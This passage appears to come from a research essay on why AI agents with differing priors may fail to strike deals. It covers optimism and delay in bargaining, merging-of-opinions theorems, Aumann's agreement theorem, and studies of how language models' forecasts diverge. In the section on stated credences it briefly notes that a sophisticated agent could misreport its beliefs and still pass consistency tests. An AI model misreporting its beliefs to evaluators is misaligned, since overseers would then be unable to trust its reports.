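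Fey and Ramsay's 2011 result, that a guaranteed peace has to satisfy each side's strongest type, also applies here. A settlement can't give strong countries more than weak ones, because a weak country would claim to be strong. In the example, each country would therefore need 60, for a total of 120. Peace is certain only if war costs each country at least 20, because a strong country then expects no more than 50 from fighting.

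The 2007 argument also depends on the common prior. Suppose neither country has private information and each gives itself a 70% chance of winning. Each already knows what the other believes, so it learns nothing from the other's willingness to fight. Each expects 60 and agrees to fight, even under the rule that war requires both. Sharing evidence wouldn't help, because neither country has any to reveal. The 2007 result is therefore little reassurance about AI agents whose developers gave them different priors.

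### Bargaining over many rounds

Talks end when a case goes to trial, but in many negotiations the parties can refuse an offer and keep bargaining. What they expect from refusing then depends on how they think later rounds will go. *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) studies optimism in this setting.

Two players divide a dollar. In each round, one player, picked at random, proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the dollar shrinks to a fraction $\delta$ of its value and they move to the next round. The proposer has the advantage because it needs to offer only what the other expects from waiting. Being picked more often therefore gives a player more bargaining power, and players can disagree about how often each will be picked. In real negotiations, a mediator might decide whose proposal to put forward.

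In a two-round game with a $\delta$ of 0.6, a dollar received in the second round is worth 60 cents now. Each player is certain of being picked to make the offer in the last round, and knows that the other is just as certain. Whoever is picked then can take the whole dollar, because the other player would get nothing by refusing. Each player therefore needs at least 60 cents to settle now, but they have only a dollar to split, so they wait and the dollar loses 40 cents of its value.

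For longer games, we need to know what each player expects at every stage. Let $V_t^i$ be what player $i$ expects from round $t$ onward, measured in round-$t$ money, and let $S_t$ be the sum of the two players' expectations. This sum can exceed a dollar because the players disagree. If they wait, they expect a total of $\delta S_{t+1}$ in today's money. When this is more than 1, no division satisfies both and they don't agree in round $t$. When it is less, the proposer gives the other player the value of waiting and keeps the rest, so being picked is worth

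$$R_t = \max\{1 - \delta S_{t+1},\, 0\}$$

Player $i$ has a credence of $p_t^i$ that it will be picked in round $t$, so its expectation is

$$V_t^i = p_t^i R_t + \delta E_i[V_{t+1}^i]$$

where $E_i$ is the average according to player $i$'s own credences. Yildiz measures the players' optimism about a round by $y_t = p_t^1 + p_t^2 - 1$. It is zero if their credences about who will be picked agree, and 1 if both are certain that they will be picked themselves. If they learn nothing about later rounds as they go, adding the two expectations gives $S_t = 1 + y_t R_t$ in any round in which they would agree, and $S_t = \delta S_{t+1}$ in any other.

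### Why lasting optimism can lead to immediate agreement

Now give the same players four rounds, numbered 0 to 3, and let both be certain that they will be picked in every one. We can solve the game by working backwards from the last round:

| Round | Total expected from waiting | Outcome if they get there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | The proposer takes everything |
| 2 | 1.20 | No agreement |
| 1 | 0.72 | The proposer keeps 64% |
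| 0 | 0.768 | The proposer keeps 62% |

The agents settle immediately, in round 0. In round 1, both would know that if they failed to agree, they would also fail in round 2 and face a long wait until round 3, so each would accept 36% of what is left. Each is as sure as ever of being picked in round 1, but being picked then is worth much less than being picked in the last round, so neither turns down a deal in round 0 for the chance of it.

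Yildiz proves that this holds generally if the players do not revise their credences about later rounds during the talks. Suppose the total the players expect next round, $S_{t+1}$, is between 1 and $1/\delta$, which is low enough for them to agree now. Being picked this round is then worth at most $1 - \delta$. Since $y_t$ is at most 1, the total $S_t$ is at most $2 - \delta$, which is never more than $1/\delta$. $S_t$ is also at least 1 because the players are optimistic. So they would agree in the round before as well, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

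The players may still disagree near the end, but only for a limited number of rounds. Their expected payoffs never add up to more than two dollars, and once delay would reduce that total below one dollar, waiting no longer looks attractive. If each refusal reduces the dollar's value by 1%, they can disagree for up to 68 rounds. If they remain optimistic for longer than that, they agree at the start. If there is no final round and their optimism never ends, they agree immediately, however optimistic they are.

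The theorem covers only optimism about shares in a future deal. But a party can go to trial or to war without the other's agreement. In an example from Yildiz, each player is sure that it will soon have an outside option worth $B$ and that the other will have none. If $B$ is 0.6 and $\delta$ is 0.9, each wants at least 54 cents to settle now, so they can't agree. More rounds don't help, because neither needs the other's consent to take what it expects. A long negotiation can therefore remove the harm done by optimism about bargaining power, but the settlement range in the litigation model stays empty.

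### More than two parties, and a changing surplus

Persistent optimism can also delay a deal when three or more parties must all agree. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) gives an example with three players, five rounds and a $\delta$ of 0.57, in which each player is certain of being picked to propose in every round. The proposer in the second round would keep about 60% of the dollar, so each player wants about 34 cents to settle in the first. These demands add up to slightly more than a dollar, so the players wait one round and lose 43 cents. In longer games like this, rounds in which the players would agree alternate with stretches in which they would not.

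The two-player argument fails with three players because the measure of optimism, $y$, can then be as high as 2. A small gain from being picked can therefore raise the total the players expect by twice as much. Delay requires $\delta y$ to be greater than 1, which is impossible with two players. Ali also finds that majority voting can waste less than unanimity when the parties are optimistic.

In *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, Ortner (2012) returns to two players but lets the amount they divide change at random. Suppose it is now 84 cents and has a 50% chance each round of rising to a dollar and staying there. With a $\delta$ of 0.9, waiting for the dollar is worth about 82 cents, so they should settle now. But each expects to be the proposer when the amount rises, and the shares they expect from waiting add up to about 86 cents, so they wait.

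In both papers, the loss disappears as offers become more frequent. If the next chance to propose comes soon, an agent loses almost nothing by refusing an offer, so the proposer can't extract much and the agents have little to be optimistic about. Software agents can exchange offers very quickly, so they might avoid most of these losses. But faster offers would not shorten a delay caused by a fixed deadline or by waiting for evidence.

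### Deadlines

A deadline recreates the problem of the two-round game, because whoever makes the last offer can demand almost everything. Suppose the last offer is $k$ rounds away and $y$ is the players' optimism about who will make it. Together they expect at least $\delta^k(1 + y)$ from waiting. If that total is more than 1 in every earlier round, they don't settle until the deadline.

Suppose two players are each certain of making the last offer, which is ten rounds away, and each refusal shrinks the dollar by 5%. Each expects about 60 cents from waiting, so they wait, and 40% of the dollar is gone by the time they agree. If the last offer were 20 rounds away and each player expected to be picked to make every offer, each would expect only 36 cents from waiting for the last one, so they would settle at once. A nearby deadline can therefore be worse than a distant one. According to Yildiz's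 review, the loss can reach about half the dollar. It can't exceed half, because two players who each expect to take everything will wait only if at least half the dollar will be left at the end.

The players know from the start that they will wait and that waiting is wasteful. They don't agree on a better division because each expects the last round to favor it. Both would prefer a bet in which whoever is picked next takes the whole dollar, but the model doesn't allow one. This differs from the usual delay under private information, where some type of player typically settles immediately.

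Yildiz also reports work with Simsek in which players hold out less for the last minute when the date of the deadline is more uncertain. The effect is stronger when bargaining power lasts longer, because each side then has more to gain from holding it at the right moment.

### Waiting to persuade

The immediate-agreement theorem assumes that the players' credences about later rounds stay the same. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz lets them learn from who is picked to make offers, and finds that this can cause delay even without a deadline. Each optimistic player expects the evidence to show that their own position is strong. If the other player is open to evidence, it may be worth waiting for them to see it and accept worse terms.

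In the model, each player treats player 1's chance of being picked as fixed but unknown. Player $i$ starts with a credence of $m_i/n$ that player 1 will be picked in a given round. After $t$ rounds in which player 1 has been picked $m$ times, this becomes

$$\frac{m_i + m}{n + t}$$

The players hold their initial views as firmly as if they had already seen $n$ rounds. Their optimism after $t$ rounds is $(m_1 - m_2)/(n + t)$. It falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and it doesn't depend on who is picked.

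Suppose $n$ is 10, $m_1$ is 8 and $m_2$ is 2, so each player starts with a credence of 0.8 that it will be picked. Each refusal costs 1%. In the model's solution, the players go through 11 rounds of refusals before they settle, which costs them about 10% of the dollar. Each player expects to be picked in about nine of those rounds, and expects the other to accept much worse terms as a result. For example, if player 1 were picked nine times, player 2's credence that player 1 will be picked in future would rise from 0.2 to 0.52.

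They settle well before their disagreement has gone away. After 11 rounds, their optimism has dropped only from 0.6 to 0.29, and it would take 584 rounds to fall to the level Yildiz considers negligible. They settle when further evidence will no longer change the other side's mind quickly enough to justify waiting. Yildiz shows that there can't be any more delay once their optimism falls by less than $(1 - \delta)/\delta$ per round. Very firm views therefore prevent delay. If the same players started with the same credences but held them as firmly as if they had seen 60 earlier rounds instead of 10, they would settle immediately.

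The review puts the possible loss from this kind of delay at about 17% of the pie. More patient players may wait longer, though they also lose less from each round of waiting. Making offers more frequently doesn't remove the delay if the evidence still takes time to arrive.

Yildiz describes a related model by Thanassoulis in which a seller and a buyer disagree about whether a second buyer exists. If the second buyer appeared, competition would push the price up to the full value of the good. While no one appears, both become less confident that a second buyer exists, and they eventually settle. Suppose a second buyer who exists has about a 10% chance of appearing each week, each week of delay shrinks the gain from trade by 1%, and the current buyer would get 40% of that gain by settling now. The two will wait as long as the seller's credence that a second buyer exists is more than 0.25 above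 the current buyer's. Making the seller more optimistic can end the wait, because a seller who is nearly certain that a second buyer exists learns so slowly from their absence that the current buyer may give in.

Watanabe applied the idea to medical malpractice claims filed in Florida between 1985 and 1999. In his fitted model, plaintiffs start with an average credence of 0.96 that they will win, while defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 0.30. The model estimates that plaintiffs would win 50% of the time. It also predicts an average of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, compared with 7.4 in the data. These results fit the theory well, but Watanabe inferred the credences from when and how the parties settled rather than asking them what they believed. Private information could also produce some of the same delays.

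### Why each side gains by being optimistic

A player gets better terms if the other side knows it is optimistic, whether or not its optimism is justified. Suppose two players bargain with no final round, credences that never change and a $\delta$ of 0.9. If both think they are equally likely to be picked to propose in each round, they settle at once, and a player gets 55 cents if it proposes first and 45 if it doesn't. If player 1 becomes certain that it will always be picked, and player 2 knows this, player 1 gets 69 cents if it proposes first and 62 if it doesn't. Player 2 still thinks player 1 is wrong, but it has to offer enough to stop player 1 from waiting.

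*Waiting to Persuade* notes that if players could choose their credences and show them to each other before bargaining, both choosing extreme optimism would be an equilibrium. In this example, their shares would again be almost equal and they would still settle immediately. But if they had two rounds left instead of an endless series, the same credences would make them wait and lose 10% of the dollar. Principals who set their agents' priors separately would have the same reason to make them optimistic.

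If the players can't see each other's credences, they may refuse reasonable offers to seem more optimistic than they are. *Bargaining without a Common Prior* gives an example where this uncertainty causes delay even without pretence. Player 1 is certain that it will make every offer. Player 2 probably agrees, but may privately believe that it will make the next one. With a $\delta$ of 0.6, player 1 would have to offer 24 cents to satisfy the more optimistic type. If player 1 thinks there is less than a 24% chance of facing that type, it does better to offer nothing and risk a refusal.

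## Why credences differ and may stay apart despite more data

Principals may gain by making their agents optimistic, but agents' credences can also differ without anyone intending it. Developers use different data, designs and amounts of computation, and every training run involves some randomness. The resulting differences in credences would matter less if they disappeared as agents observed the same events. A 1962 theorem gives conditions under which agents' predictions converge. Credences about other agents often don't meet those conditions, or meet them but still differ in ways that matter for a deal.

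### Differences that arise in training

Training data alone can make two networks disagree, as it did for the coin-forecasting networks in Feder and Urbanke's experiment.

Two agents with limited computation can have the same evidence but different credences, because one may have worked out more of what the evidence implies. Suppose both have the full text of a contract, and a reader must follow five cross-references to see that a penalty applies. An agent that stops after three will think the penalty less likely than an agent that follows all five. The first agent needs time to follow the other two references, so more documents won't close the gap. Extra thinking doesn't always change forecasts much, though. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had language models forecast more than 1,300 real-world events, and versions of GPT-5 with high, medium and minimal reasoning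 effort gave similar forecasts.

Even two training runs with the same data and design can produce different models if their random seeds differ. The seed determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees its training examples. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared small language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. It measured how far apart the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) were at many points during training.

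The models' predictions became more similar while the models were learning how common each token is. They diverged sharply when the models began to use context, even though all the models kept getting better at prediction. Later the predictions slowly converged again, faster among the larger models, while those of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. The seed mattered most for rare tokens, on which the predictions differed more at the end of training than before it. If the same is true of rare situations, seeds would affect an agent's credences about an unfamiliar opponent's threat more than its credences about everyday matters.

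Current models are far larger than these, and the trend with size suggests that seeds matter less for them. *PolyPythias* (2025), which released ten training runs at each of five sizes, also found training largely stable, with some exceptions. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that two of the 410-million-parameter runs were far from all the others after sudden jumps in their training error. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of these two seeds among their five, so their figures for the largest models may overstate the usual divergence.

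Seeds also matter when developers fine-tune a finished model for a particular use. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that two fine-tuned models can have the same accuracy and still answer individual cases differently. A principal that checked only its agent's average score would miss these differences.

### How similar different developers' models are

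Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often. But accurate models made similar mistakes even when their developers and architectures differed, so the differences between developers' models may shrink as the models improve.

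*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar when 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two different models correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty estimates from different models carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more similar between models from the same family than between other models.

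Models agreed most closely on football. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), models from seven developers gave probabilities of a win, draw or loss for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Their probabilities correlated at 0.94 on average. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was 0.0044. On a yes-or-no question near even odds, two models with that divergence would differ by less than 0.1 in probability. In the lawsuit with a stake of 100 and trial costs of 10 each, two parties that close could settle. But football is probably an easy case, because results, rankings and betting odds are public and plentiful.

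On a wider range of questions, some models disagreed much more. Yang and colleagues gave every model the same news reports and market prices, yet the forecasts of two Llama 4 models, both developed by Meta, were 0.43 apart on average. This distance combines the differences over all of an event's possible outcomes. For an event with two outcomes, it would mean that the models' probabilities for each outcome differed by about 0.3. A gap that large would be enough to prevent a settlement in the lawsuit if each side were the more optimistic about its own case.

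Models' forecasting errors can also correlate highly without a shared bias. If the error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, every model's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters that picked numbers between 0 and 1 at random would then have errors that correlate at 0.75 if half of the events happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) uses this definition and reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 across 568 questions. It concludes that the three work like a single forecaster with some noise, but 0.77 is barely above 0.75, so it is weak evidence that the models share a bias.

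A shared mistake harms bargaining less than a difference in credences does. If a plaintiff and a defendant both put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.8 when it is really 0.5, they can still settle, though the terms will favour the plaintiff. Similar models might therefore reach deals more easily than their accuracy would suggest. But these studies don't show how similar the models would be in a negotiation, because the models didn't have to answer questions about each other's private information or take opposite sides in a dispute.

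### Whether stated credences match choices

All these comparisons use models' answers. An agent's stated credence may differ from the one that best explains its choices, and the outcome of the threat game depends on those choices.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four medical tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition in the same patient, rule it out or decline to decide. They didn't assume that the models valued any particular outcome, because two requirements follow without that assumption.

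One requirement is that the stated probability should include everything the model used to judge whether the patient was ill. Suppose a model states 0.3 for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 18 of those 40 (45%) and 12 of the other 60 (20%) turn out to be ill, the stated 0.3 is right on average, but the model's diagnoses reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

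All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though the failures were mostly small for the strongest models. Using the model's choice as well as its stated probability to predict the true condition reduced the error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama.

The other requirement is that choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly moved the wrong way in only one. Stated credences are therefore useful for predicting what these models will do, but a Target that states a credence of 0.3 might still refuse one threat and give in to another because its choices also depend on something other than that credence.

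Each model's own probabilities were also often inconsistent with one another. A patient's probability of illness before a further observation should equal the average of the probabilities of illness given each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Most of the time, the models, including some that had done well on the tests of their choices, deviated from this rule by more than a simple statistical model did.

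Passing the tests would not show that a model is honest. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### When shared data closes the gap

Suppose two agents watch how often a third carries out its threats. Both treat each threat as having the same unknown chance of being carried out, independent of the others. Agent A starts with a credence of 0.1 that the next threat will be carried out, and agent B with 0.9. A's prior is the distribution Beta(1, 9), which works as if it had already seen one threat carried out and nine dropped. B's is Beta(9, 1), the reverse. If they then see $h$ threats carried out in $n$ cases, their credences about the next one become

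$$\frac{1+h}{10+n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{9+h}{10+n}$$

The gap between them is $8/(10+n)$, whatever the agents see:

| Shared observations | Gap between the credences |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.20 |
| 70 | 0.10 |
| 790 | 0.01 |

Optimism faded by the same arithmetic in Yildiz's model of waiting to persuade. In the lawsuit, a gap of 0.2 still allows a settlement, so 30 shared observations would be enough.

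David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that predictions come together in a much wider range of cases. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, states it for two agents with credences $P$ and $Q$ over everything they might ever observe. After $n$ shared observations, let $d_n$ be the largest difference between their credences in any event that future observations could settle:

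$$d_n = \sup_E \left| P(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right|$$

If $P$ gives some probability to everything that $Q$ considers possible, then $Q$ is certain that $d_n$ will go to zero. If neither agent rules out anything the other considers possible, both are certain of this, even if they disagree about how likely those possibilities are.

The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities the two agents assigned in advance to the observations so far. While their forecasts differ, new observations tend to move this ratio. Under the theorem's condition, the ratio settles at a finite value above zero, which is possible only if the forecasts converge to each other.

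Merging in this sense takes much longer than agreement about the next observation. QuantEcon simulates a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, observed by agents with priors of Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1). After 600 tosses, their credences about the next toss are only 0.011 apart, but $d_n$ is still 0.23. They disagree most about whether the long-run share of heads will be above a value close to both their estimates. Because $d_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, reaching 0.05 would take about 14,000 tosses. Agents could therefore agree about an opponent's next move and still value a contract differently if its payments depended on whether the opponent's long-run record passed some threshold.

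Agents can also fail the condition without ever seeing anything they had ruled out. Suppose agent A is certain that each threat has a 60% chance of being carried out, and agent B is certain that the chance is 40%. Both consider every finite record of threats possible, but A is certain that the share carried out will approach 60% in the long run, and B is certain that it won't. If the share settles at 50%, each will attribute the difference to chance, and their credences will stay 0.2 apart forever.

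*Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that short-range predictions can converge in many cases that fail Blackwell and Dubins's condition. For instance, it is enough for an agent to spread its credence around the true process. If the true chance of an event is 65%, an agent with a Beta prior gives that exact value zero probability, as it does every other exact value, but its forecasts still approach 65%.

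High-stakes bargaining may offer few shared observations, and the theorem doesn't specify how many are needed. The theorem also covers only predictions of what the agents will observe. Agents can agree on all of these predictions and still disagree about why an opponent behaves as it does, which an agent often needs to know.

### Two explanations that no data can separate

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton 2021) gives an example based on the ultimatum game. The Proposer, which suggests the split, has seen the Responder play many times and refuse low offers. The Responder may have refused them because it dislikes unfair treatment for its own sake, or because it is building a reputation that will bring it better offers later.

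Let $s$ be the share offered, and suppose that the Responder considers anything below 0.4 unfair. Accepting an unfair offer costs it $F$ in resentment, while refusing one earns it $I$ in expected future gains. It therefore accepts an unfair offer when

$$s - F > I, \quad\text{or}\quad s > F + I$$

and it accepts any offer of 0.4 or more. In the fairness model, $F$ is 0.15 and $I$ is 0.05. In the reputation model, $F$ is 0.05 and $I$ is 0.15. The sum is 0.2 in both, so both predict that the Responder will refuse offers below 0.2 and accept offers above it. Every game the Proposer observes is equally likely under the two models, so the Bayes factor is always 1. A Proposer that starts with a credence of 0.9 in the reputation model will still be at 0.9 after a million games, and one that starts at 0.5 will still be at 0.5. (No loss function that scores only how well a model fits the data could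 choose between the two.)

Now suppose the Proposer faces the Responder in a game that both know to be the last. A reputation is now worthless, so $I$ drops out and only $F$ matters. The Responder will accept anything above 0.15 if the fairness model is true, and anything above 0.05 if the reputation model is true. The Proposer's best offer is just above one of these figures:

| Offer | Proposer's payoff if the fairness model is true | Proposer's payoff if the reputation model is true | Expected payoff at a credence of 0.9 in reputation |
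|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Just above 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

With a credence of $q$ in the reputation model, the Proposer makes the lower offer when $0.95q > 0.85$, or when $q$ is above about 0.895. At $q = 0.9$ it offers 0.05. If the fairness model is true, the Responder refuses and both get nothing. A Proposer with a credence of 0.5 would offer 0.15, and the Responder would accept.

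The Proposer risks 0.85 for an expected gain of only 0.005. Its decision depends on whether its prior is above or below 0.895, and it has seen no evidence relevant to that. As Clifton acknowledges, the example is deliberately unfavourable because the Proposer starts with a high credence in the wrong model. But if separately trained agents have different priors, some may well be on the wrong side of such a threshold.

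Observations from a different setting could distinguish the two models. If the Responder were offered 0.1 in a game it knew to be its last, it would accept only if the reputation model were true. A Proposer with a credence of 0.9 would expect to gain 0.085 from learning which model is true before making its own offer.

### Agents that hide what they are

The Responder may not want the Proposer to learn which model is true. Clifton notes that agents sometimes act so that others can't infer their private information, for example by refusing low offers to look more resolute than they are. In game theory, pooling means that different types of agent behave identically, so observers can't tell them apart by their behavior.

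This can spoil a test. Suppose, in the same example, that the Proposer tests the Responder with an offer of 0.1 before making a final offer. If the reputation model is true, the Responder loses 0.05 in utility by refusing the test. But if the Proposer takes the refusal as proof of the fairness model, it will raise its final offer from 0.05 to 0.15. The Responder then gains 0.1, which is more than it lost, so refusing is worthwhile.

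A Proposer that understands this will give less weight to a refusal. The test would have settled the question if the Responder had answered sincerely. But in one equilibrium of this extended game, a Responder that cares only about its reputation refuses the test about 94% of the time, so a refusal lowers the Proposer's credence in the reputation model only from 0.9 to 0.895. After a refusal, the Proposer makes the higher final offer half the time.

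Clifton adds that agents modelling one another makes the problem worse, because each further layer adds explanations that can fit the same behaviour.

### Disagreement about how to read the evidence

The ultimatum game was set up so that the two models made identical predictions. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that lasting disagreement can also arise in ordinary learning problems if the agents aren't sure how reliable their evidence is.

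Suppose two agents want to know whether a country is complying with a treaty. A monitor issues a report every day, and in the long run 60% of the reports say that the country complies. This could mean that the country complies and the monitor is right 60% of the time. It could also mean that the country is cheating and has fooled the monitor so often that it is right only 40% of the time. Let $f_C(r)$ be the weight an agent gives to the monitor being right a fraction $r$ of the time if the country complies, and $f_V(r)$ the weight it gives to this if the country violates the treaty. After enough reports, the agent's odds are

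$$\text{odds of compliance} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{f_C(0.6)}{f_V(0.4)}$$

Both agents start with a credence of 0.5 in compliance and see the same reports, 60% of which indicate compliance. Agent A thinks that an honest but mediocre monitor is nine times as likely as a fooled one, so its credence rises to 0.9. Agent B expects cheats to tamper with monitors and holds the opposite view, so its credence falls to 0.1. More reports won't bring them closer, because both already know the 60% share and agree on what the next report will probably show.

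Acemoglu and colleagues show that even when both agents are nearly sure how reliable the monitor is, whether their disagreement disappears with more data depends on how much credence they keep in the alternatives. Suppose agent A is nearly sure that the monitor is right 60% of the time, and agent B is nearly sure that it is right 80% of the time. If 60% of the reports say that the country complies, that is what A would expect from a compliant country, so A concludes that it complies. B is surprised either way, because the monitor is 20 points less reliable than B expected if the country complies, and 40 points less if it doesn't.

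If B's credence in different levels of reliability follows a narrow bell curve, the larger surprise is so much less likely than the smaller one that B reaches nearly the same conclusion as A. But if B's credence falls with the square of the distance from what it expected, the larger surprise is a quarter as likely as the smaller. This gives B odds of 4 to 1 for compliance, so its credence stops at 0.8 while A is nearly certain. This holds however sure B was at the start. Small differences in how agents treat unlikely possibilities can therefore lead to a lasting gap in their credences.

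Language models read the same evidence differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), models from seven developers scored 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.52. It was 0.85 for how positive the managers' answers sounded but only 0.32 for how far those answers reflected a culture of integrity. Clear instructions didn't prevent disagreement. The lowest correlation, 0.23, was for a measure whose instructions specified exactly which kinds of words to count.

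About a third of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another third came from some models consistently scoring higher than others, which a counterpart could learn to correct for. The rest came from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. Newer models' scores were closer together, though a substantial gap remained. The scores are ratings of text, not credences, but agents that read a company's statements this differently could also draw different conclusions from an opponent's messages.

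In the treaty example, an inspection that showed whether the country had complied would end the disagreement. If the agents saw enough inspection results, they would also learn how reliable the monitor is in each case. The disagreement lasts only because they never find out whether the country complied. This kind of uncertainty may be common in bargaining, since an opponent that backs down or gets what it demands never has to show whether it would have carried out its threat.

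### Opponents who are also learning

The agents in these examples mostly observe processes they don't influence. In a repeated negotiation, however, each agent tries to predict an opponent that is also learning and adjusting to it.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to repeated games. They concluded that the players will eventually agree about how the game will go, provided neither player's prior rules out what will actually happen (as recounted in Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). It is enough for each player to give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

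John Nachbar showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that it can be hard for two players to each have a prior that allows for the other's actual strategy. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in every round. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player's prior covers a wide range of predictable patterns, including the one the other player follows. Each would then learn to predict the other's next move. But if the first player is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails, and a first player who foresees that will choose tails too. They can't both predict correctly and both respond well, so at least one of them must be using a strategy that the other's prior left out.

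The players avoid this problem if both toss fair coins and each believes from the start that the other is doing so. But then their beliefs already match an equilibrium, and they have nothing to learn. Nachbar's result is about whether players who start with a broad range of possibilities can reach such beliefs by learning.

Giving some probability to every strategy a computer could carry out doesn't solve the problem either. In general, no computer program can do this and always find the exact best response. Two agents that did both would therefore each use a strategy outside the other's prior.

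Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein avoid this problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They give the agents a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what any program will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, as in matching pennies, the oracle answers at random with suitable probabilities. With this oracle, they can define a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best responses of agents whose priors cover the whole set. Each agent can then give positive probability to an opponent that is learning about it in the same way.

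Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor developed the approach further in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). When the players know the rules of the repeated game, they learn to predict each other as Kalai and Lehrer described. When they don't know the rules, they can still approach an equilibrium by picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to their credence, and acting on it for a while before picking again. A real computer can approximate the oracle with answers that eventually settle on the right ones, but there is no general limit on how long this takes.

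The solution also requires the agents to use the same oracle. A game with several equilibria can have several valid oracles, each leading the agents to a different equilibrium. Developers who built their agents separately would first have to agree on which oracle to use.

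## Whether honest exchange of estimates produces agreement

Agents that read shared data differently can also learn from each other's conclusions. Hearing that a careful colleague puts the chance of rain at 20% tells you something about the weather, even if you haven't seen the colleague's charts. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that agents with a common prior can't openly disagree once they have fully taken each other's estimates into account. If his conditions held for two negotiating agents, they could close the gap between their credences just by exchanging estimates.

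### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considers two agents with credences in the same claim. He shows that these credences must be equal if:

- the agents have a common prior,
- each agent updates on its own evidence by Bayes' rule, and
- their current credences are common knowledge, which means that both agents know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

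The agents can have entirely different evidence, and neither needs to know what the other has seen. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain that a person's opinion summarises everything that person knows, so knowing the opinion is enough to remove any disagreement that comes only from different information.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. A sees only the first coin, B sees only the second, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. The four possible states, HH, HT, TH and TT, each have a prior of 0.25. A's evidence divides them into two cells, {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}, and A knows which cell contains the true state. Game theorists call this division A's information partition. B's partition is {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}. Every cell contains one state in which the coins match and one in which they don't, so each agent has a credence of 0.5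 whatever it sees. Each can work this out about the other, so the credences are common knowledge.

The proof takes the smallest set of states, $S$, that the agents commonly know to contain the truth. In the example, $S$ is all four states. A's credence must be the same number, $q_A$, in every one of its cells within $S$, or it would not be common knowledge. The average of A's credence over those cells is then also $q_A$. But that average is simply the prior probability of the claim within $S$. The same reasoning applies to B, so if $\pi$ is the common prior,

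$$q_A = \pi(\text{claim} \mid S) = q_B$$

Agents can agree without pooling what they know. In the example they agree on 0.5, although they would know the answer for certain if they showed each other their coins. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate such agents agree on is approximately correct. Agreeing on 0.5 is still enough to avoid a failed settlement.

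### When the priors differ

Now suppose that A suspects someone of rigging the coins to match, while B suspects someone of rigging them to differ:

| Coins | A's prior | B's prior |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| HT | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| TH | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| TT | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A's credence that the coins match is 0.8 whichever face it sees, and B's is 0.2. If both know these priors, their credences are common knowledge, but they still disagree. A learns nothing when B announces 0.2, because B would have announced 0.2 whichever face it saw. The proof fails at its last step because A's average equals A's prior for the claim, 0.8, while B's average equals B's prior, 0.2.

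These agents could still end their disagreement by showing each other their coins, because each has evidence that its estimate doesn't convey. The parties to the lawsuit have no evidence left to share, because they reached their credences of 0.7 and 0.4 after reading the same testimony.

### Whether rational agents ought to share a prior

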